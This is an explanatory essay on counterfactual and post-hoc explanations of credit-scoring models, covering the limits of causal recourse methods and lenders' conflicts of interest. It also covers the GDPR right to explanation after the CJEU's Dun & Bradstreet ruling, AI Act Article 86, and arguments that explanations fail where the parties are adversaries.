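- The features matter only for the decision in question.
- The model stays the same over time, responds in one direction as a feature rises, and has only two outcomes.

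An action that changes one feature can also change others. Suppose an applicant learns that a higher income would have secured a loan, and moves to a better-paid job. Their length of employment drops to zero, and if the model also uses that feature, the bank may refuse them again. If the applicant instead waits for a raise in the old job, income and length of employment both increase, so a smaller raise than the one given in the explanation would be enough.

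Karimi and colleagues address this by adding a causal model, a set of equations for how features affect one another. If their applicant changes one feature and the other stays the same, income has to reach 100 or savings have to reach 30. But if people save 30 per cent of their income, every 10 of added income brings 3 of added savings. A raise of 10 then adds 10 + 5 × 3 = 25 points, which is what the applicant lacked, so an income of 85 is enough. An applicant who followed the original advice and raised their income to 100 would have savings of 32.5 and a score of 262.5, far more than the bank required.

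In general, the program first works out what is particular to the applicant (here, savings 2.5 higher than 30 per cent of income). It then changes the feature the applicant would act on, recalculates everything that depends on it, and runs the model on the result. For 50 people in a German credit dataset, following advice from the earlier methods would have taken on average 39 per cent more effort with a logistic regression and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. This comparison favours Karimi and colleagues' method, because they measured effort within the same causal model that the method used for optimisation.

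They also admit that the true causal model is rarely known. An applicant who raises their income to 85 but spends the whole raise on childcare still has savings of 25, scores 210, and is refused again. The cruder advice to raise income to 100 would have worked for them. Causal advice requires a smaller change, but the applicant bears the risk if the equations are wrong.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal relations between variables out of their counterfactuals. They were thinking of people who check their own files for mistakes, and correcting a wrong income figure does not change the recorded savings. The objection that counterfactuals ignore causal relations is therefore weak when people use them as grounds for a complaint.

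Barocas and colleagues add that an explanation doesn't mention what the applicant must leave unchanged. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, show that better search methods cannot fully solve this. They define nine desirable properties of a counterfactual method and prove which of them can be satisfied together. In the weak version of one property, the new values change the decision if everything else stays the same, as an income of 100 does at Karimi's bank. In the strong version, the new values change the decision whatever happens to the other features, which would take an income of 225, enough for an applicant with no savings. No method can offer the strong guarantee and also always have an answer that consists only of new values. A lender that wants to give dependable advice therefore has to state the conditions under which it holds.

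Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual, and nearly all existing methods produce only one of them. Another type identifies facts about the case without which the decision would have been different. This sounds closer to a justification, but such facts often don't exist. For example, a bank that refused an applicant with an income of 75 would also have refused them at 74, so the income of 75 is not such a fact.

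**Comparing features.** One lender's data may equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. The same applicant would then get different advice from each, for reasons unrelated to how hard either change is to make. The ready-made cost functions in the paper by Ustun and colleagues also have this problem, because they measure changes in population percentiles. Custom weights are better if someone knows how to set them.

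In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, which Saarland University lists as accepted at FAccT, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose that applicants mark the features they cannot change, and optionally rank or score the others by difficulty, before a program searches for changes to recommend. When the program avoided the features people had ruled out, its advice became substantially less likely to reverse the decision or to describe a realistic applicant. Using rankings weakened the advice less, but did not stop the program from recommending changes to the features people found hardest to change.

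The loss of valid advice should probably not count against the method, because those applicants couldn't have followed the impersonal advice either. Asking also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult and how realistic the advice was. A check that assumes everyone can change the same things would have missed these differences and could have passed a lender as fair.

Changes that would help an applicant get a loan can also affect the rest of their life in ways the lender can't see in its data. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance will not, and should not, stay in their current job just to lengthen their employment record. A higher income, on the other hand, is worth having for many reasons besides the loan. A varied list of counterfactuals helps somewhat because the applicant can weigh the options.

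Lenders retrain their models regularly, so advice to an applicant may be out of date by the time they have made the recommended change, which can take a year. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to approve the applicant if they meet the terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a proposal that the law should treat counterfactuals as promises, but Wachter and colleagues don't go that far. Either the contract or such a law would protect the applicant against retraining. Since a counterfactual holds only while the other facts stay the same, the contract would have to list those facts, including ones the lender would rather not reveal. A lender that expected a recession would also have a motive to set stricter terms.

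A promise does not help an applicant who misses the target, for example by waiting too long when the model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Lenders can prevent this by requiring that the model's score only rise, or only fall, as a feature increases. FICO requires this for certain features, and Russell points out that a counterfactual which breaks the rule would be grounds for a complaint. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate may also learn nothing about how to get a lower rate.

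### Who chooses the explanation

Improving the advice creates new problems, and Barocas and colleagues describe three tensions that they consider unavoidable. One concerns autonomy. To recommend what is best for an applicant, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans, but collecting this information would reduce the independence the explanation was meant to restore. The questions that Budde and colleagues propose are much less intrusive, because an applicant can say that they cannot raise their income without explaining why.

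Another tension is that the lender has power over the explanation. It decides which features to mention and which interest rate to aim for, so it can choose the explanation that earns it the most money. That explanation could still be entirely true, as could a SHAP explanation for which a bank picked a convenient reference applicant.

The last tension is that a helpful set of explanations may reveal the model. The bank in Karimi's example could tell its applicant that either an income of 100 or savings of 30 would be enough. Anyone who knows that the score is a weighted sum can draw a line through those two points and recover the bank's full rule. Real models have more features and are harder to reconstruct, but a lender that regards its model as a trade secret has a reason to limit the alternatives that Russell and Mothilal and colleagues want it to provide.

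Barocas and colleagues would at least require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest considering a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's legal obligation to act in a client's best interests. This would address the conflict of interest directly, but it would be a demanding obligation for a company that is also deciding whether to lend to that person.

Finally, they propose studying what people do with these explanations, for instance by following rejected applicants who later got credit. Technical researchers have not done this. Russell, Karimi and colleagues, and Budde and colleagues all tested their methods on datasets, where a program makes the recommended change instantly and at no expense.

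## The legal right to an explanation and whether post-hoc methods can meet it

A bank can usually give a refused applicant several true explanations, and it has reasons to prefer some of them. A legal right to an explanation could limit that choice. In the European Union, the main source of such a right is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed, until the EU's highest court confirmed it in 2025. It is less clear that post-hoc explanations can serve its purpose, and a 2022 FAccT paper argues that they can't.

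### What the GDPR provides

Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to give people certain information when it obtains their data, whether from them or from somebody else. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, including after a decision. For automated decisions, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and an explanation of how the processing is likely to affect the person.

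Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human involved, express a point of view and contest the decision.

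That list of safeguards does not include an explanation. The word appears in Recital 71, which says people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own.

### The dispute over the wording

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told machine learning researchers that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how inputs relate to predictions, for example which features matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant.

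Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in the recital, and they took the omission to be deliberate. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 also arise before there is any decision to explain, so a company can only describe how its system works in general. They argued that Article 15 probably requires the same thing, since it uses the same words. On this reading, a bank must disclose that it predicts repayment from income, debt and late payments, but need not say why it refused a particular applicant. In an article from the same year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals as a type of explanation that companies could give whether or not the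 law required one.

*Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, a 2017 journal article that Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles presented at FAT* in 2018, argues that the right does exist. They took "meaningful" to require that the information make sense to the person who receives it, usually not an expert, and that it be enough for that person to use their other rights. An applicant who doesn't know why they were refused can hardly contest the refusal under Article 22. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining the system in general can be separated from explaining a single decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a complete description of the model and the applicant's data together determine the decision.

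In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that a right to information protects people, when most of them lack the time and expertise to use it. This objection applies whether or not Selbst and Powles are right about Article 15. Edwards and Veale expected more from duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's likely impact before using it.

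### A phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more than it already had. Its earlier disclosures included a score and the statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

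The agency lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, then found that the agency had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new, and the woman went to court to challenge the city's refusal to enforce it. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produce the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. She had good reason to want a check, because the information she had been sent showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

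The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. Recital 71 supports this reading, but the obligation comes from Article 15. The right covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, not software in general. It can apply to a company that only supplies a score, because the Court had already held in *SCHUFA* (December 2023) that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it.

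The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the woman's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The expert's list would therefore have given her more information, but not necessarily an explanation. A company must explain even a complex system, so a bank can't refuse on the grounds that nobody can follow several hundred decision trees.

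One paragraph of the judgment describes a counterfactual explanation without using the term. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The word "could" leaves the decision to the national court, so a counterfactual may not always be enough. The paragraph is also in some tension with the rest of the judgment. If the agency had written, "You would have got the contract at a different address," the woman would have learned nothing about the other data behind the score. The expert's examples of her data included date of birth and sex, which she would surely have wanted to know about. A cautious company would list the data it used as well as the change that would have helped.

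The judgment doesn't mention LIME or SHAP. LIME seems harder to reconcile with the judgment than SHAP, because it reports a simplified model rather than the procedure the company actually applied. SHAP values describe the real model's output, but only relative to a reference that someone has to choose.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a business secret was at risk.

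Authorities outside the EU have another reason for withholding information. In the abstract of a tutorial on FAccT's 2026 programme, Jennifer Raso, Alexandra Sinclair and Will Tao report that governments increasingly refuse to tell applicants how automated decisions work, for fear that applicants will "game the system". Their evidence comes from immigration cases in Britain and Canada.

The case also supports Edwards and Veale's argument, because few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for more than five years. The woman won a final ruling in 2019. More than five years later, the CJEU had told the Vienna court how to interpret the law, but that court still had to decide what the agency had to tell her.

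### The right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation (current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*). It applies when an organisation makes a decision based on output from a high-risk AI system, a legal category that includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

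Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It could help an applicant rejected by a loan officer who considered a model's score along with other evidence. The bank would have to explain the system's role in the decision, but the Article doesn't mention the model's internal logic. A bank might comply by disclosing that the score counted heavily and that the officer was also concerned about the applicant's debts. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, the Article is likely to have limited practical impact for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

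It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet, because in July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies, and 2 December 2027 for the postponed rules on systems such as credit scoring. The EU's amending regulation moves only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to the later date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since August 2026.

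However, the rules that define high-risk systems are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts systems already in service before those rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date, and sets a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this exempts every credit model that a private bank is using now. An applicant refused credit is therefore unlikely to be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, even though the amendment did not postpone that article, and a bank that makes no significant changes to an old model may avoid it for longer.

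### Explanations from an opponent

Under both laws, the company produces the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this defeats the explanation's purpose whenever the company and the recipient have opposed interests. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant who wants to challenge a bank. A bank that expects a challenge has no incentive to reveal anything the applicant could use.

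According to this argument, people want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and an explanation serves these purposes only if it is true. But there is no single true reason for a complicated model's output. There are many facts about how the output would vary with the inputs, and each explanation method selects and summarises some of them. There is no neutral standard for deciding which summary is correct, so whoever runs the method can choose the one they like.

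Bordt and colleagues tried several methods and models on public datasets to see how much room this leaves:

| Data | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, 12 features | Boosted decision trees | Four attribution methods explained the same prediction very differently. One version of SHAP gave age a large share, and a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains highest. |
| German credit records, 20 features | A common black-box model | Each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. |
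| German credit records | Boosted trees and logistic regression | For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression. |
| Diabetes records, 10 features | Linear regression and a random forest (many trees whose outputs are combined) | The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP explained them differently even where they agreed. |
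| Breast cancer records, 30 features | The same type of model, trained on real or on random diagnoses | The SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. |

The hundred counterfactuals are the clearest problem for an applicant. If one of them shows that she would have got the loan as a man, the bank can truthfully send her any of the others instead. The breast cancer result is worrying because a patient or doctor could not have told from the SHAP chart whether the model had been trained on real diagnoses, and was right 96 per cent of the time, or on random ones, and was right 36 per cent of the time.

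The other rows need more care. Attribution methods measure different things, as the paper acknowledges, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. A counterfactual describes one model, so it can be true even if another model would have behaved differently. These results do show that a company can change the explanation by changing the method or the model, with little or no loss of accuracy. Changing the data that SHAP uses for comparison has a similar effect. These are small demonstrations, some of them illustrated with a single person, and they don't show how often real lenders exploit this freedom. Explanations can also be falsified deliberately, but the argument doesn't depend on that, since an honest engineer might make any of the choices in the table.

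### Testing the model directly

To check whether a bank's explanations reflect its model, an outside examiner must be able to submit their own test applications and see the outputs. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with this access no longer needs the explanations. The examiner can test the model directly on cases the bank would not have chosen.

An examiner looking for sex discrimination could, for instance, submit a thousand invented applicants twice, once as men and once as women, with everything else unchanged. Any difference in the decisions must then come from the recorded sex. This test would miss discrimination by a model that is not given an applicant's sex but penalises part-time work, so the examiner should also run realistic applicants through the model and compare how many men and women it approves. A stricter comparison would include only people who would have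 repaid, but that requires repayment records, which querying the model cannot supply.

Bordt and colleagues call for more research on what querying can establish, and they don't claim that it settles every legal question. Access to the source code and training data would allow stronger tests, such as retraining the model with different settings. Even then, the examiner could not prove that the bank had picked the wrong explanation, because there is no right one to compare it with. An examiner would also need a lot of staff and money to go through a system that a large team had built.

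The argument does not apply to cooperative uses, which may well be the majority. Most of the explanations that Bhatt and colleagues found in companies went to engineers, who have no reason to mislead themselves.

Telling an applicant that direct testing would be better is not much help when she has one refusal and no access to the model. But an explanation commits the company to a statement that others can later use against it. In the Vienna case, Dun & Bradstreet's account of the woman's good credit standing contradicted the refusal, which helped persuade the court that something was wrong. The poor explanation was useful evidence, although it took a court and an expert to use it. Bordt and colleagues mention that people could also pool their decisions and explanations, which would give them a limited version of an examiner's access.

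Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, and since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed material to an authority or a court. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI, can order operators of some systems to give it access to those systems as well as explanations of them. This power mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms, so it would not normally apply to an ordinary bank's credit model.

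Review of this kind answers part of the objection. An authority with access to the model can verify exactly whether a counterfactual is true of it, and can ask how the bank chose that counterfactual from a hundred others. But if the review starts from one person's complaint about one explanation, the authority may never examine the pattern across thousands of decisions, where discrimination is easiest to see. The individual right and the direct test therefore seem to be complementary, since applicants have a motive to bring complaints that an authority has the means to investigate.

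### Choosing among equally accurate models

Bordt and colleagues write that if society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion, the only solution is to forbid black-box models and require inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They expect that most of their criticism would not apply to interpretable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties have opposing interests. They also worry that a ban could impede innovation.

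Their experiments suggest that an interpretable model can be almost as accurate as a black box. On the German credit data, logistic regression was right 74 per cent of the time and the boosted trees 76 per cent. On the diabetes data, linear regression reached 71 per cent and the random forest 74. Two or three points could still be worth a lot of money to a large lender, and two small datasets can't establish how big the gap would be on other problems. But a bank that says it needs a black box should be able to say how much accuracy it would lose without one.

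Recent work on the Rashomon effect, in which many substantively different models perform about equally well on the same data, gives this demand a firmer basis. Lesia Semenova and Chudi Zhong write in the abstract of *The Illusion of the Best Model*, another tutorial on FAccT's 2026 programme, that such models can differ in how interpretable and fair they are, which features they rely on and even what they predict for a given person. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't settle which model to use. Sometimes a company could choose an interpretable model, or a fairer one, with almost no loss of accuracy.

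The same finding limits what an interpretable model can achieve. Two simple credit formulas might be equally accurate and still disagree about an applicant, as the two diabetes models did about 6 per cent of their cases. A bank using one of them could show her the full, exact calculation behind her refusal, but she could still ask why it had not used the other formula, under which she would have got the loan.
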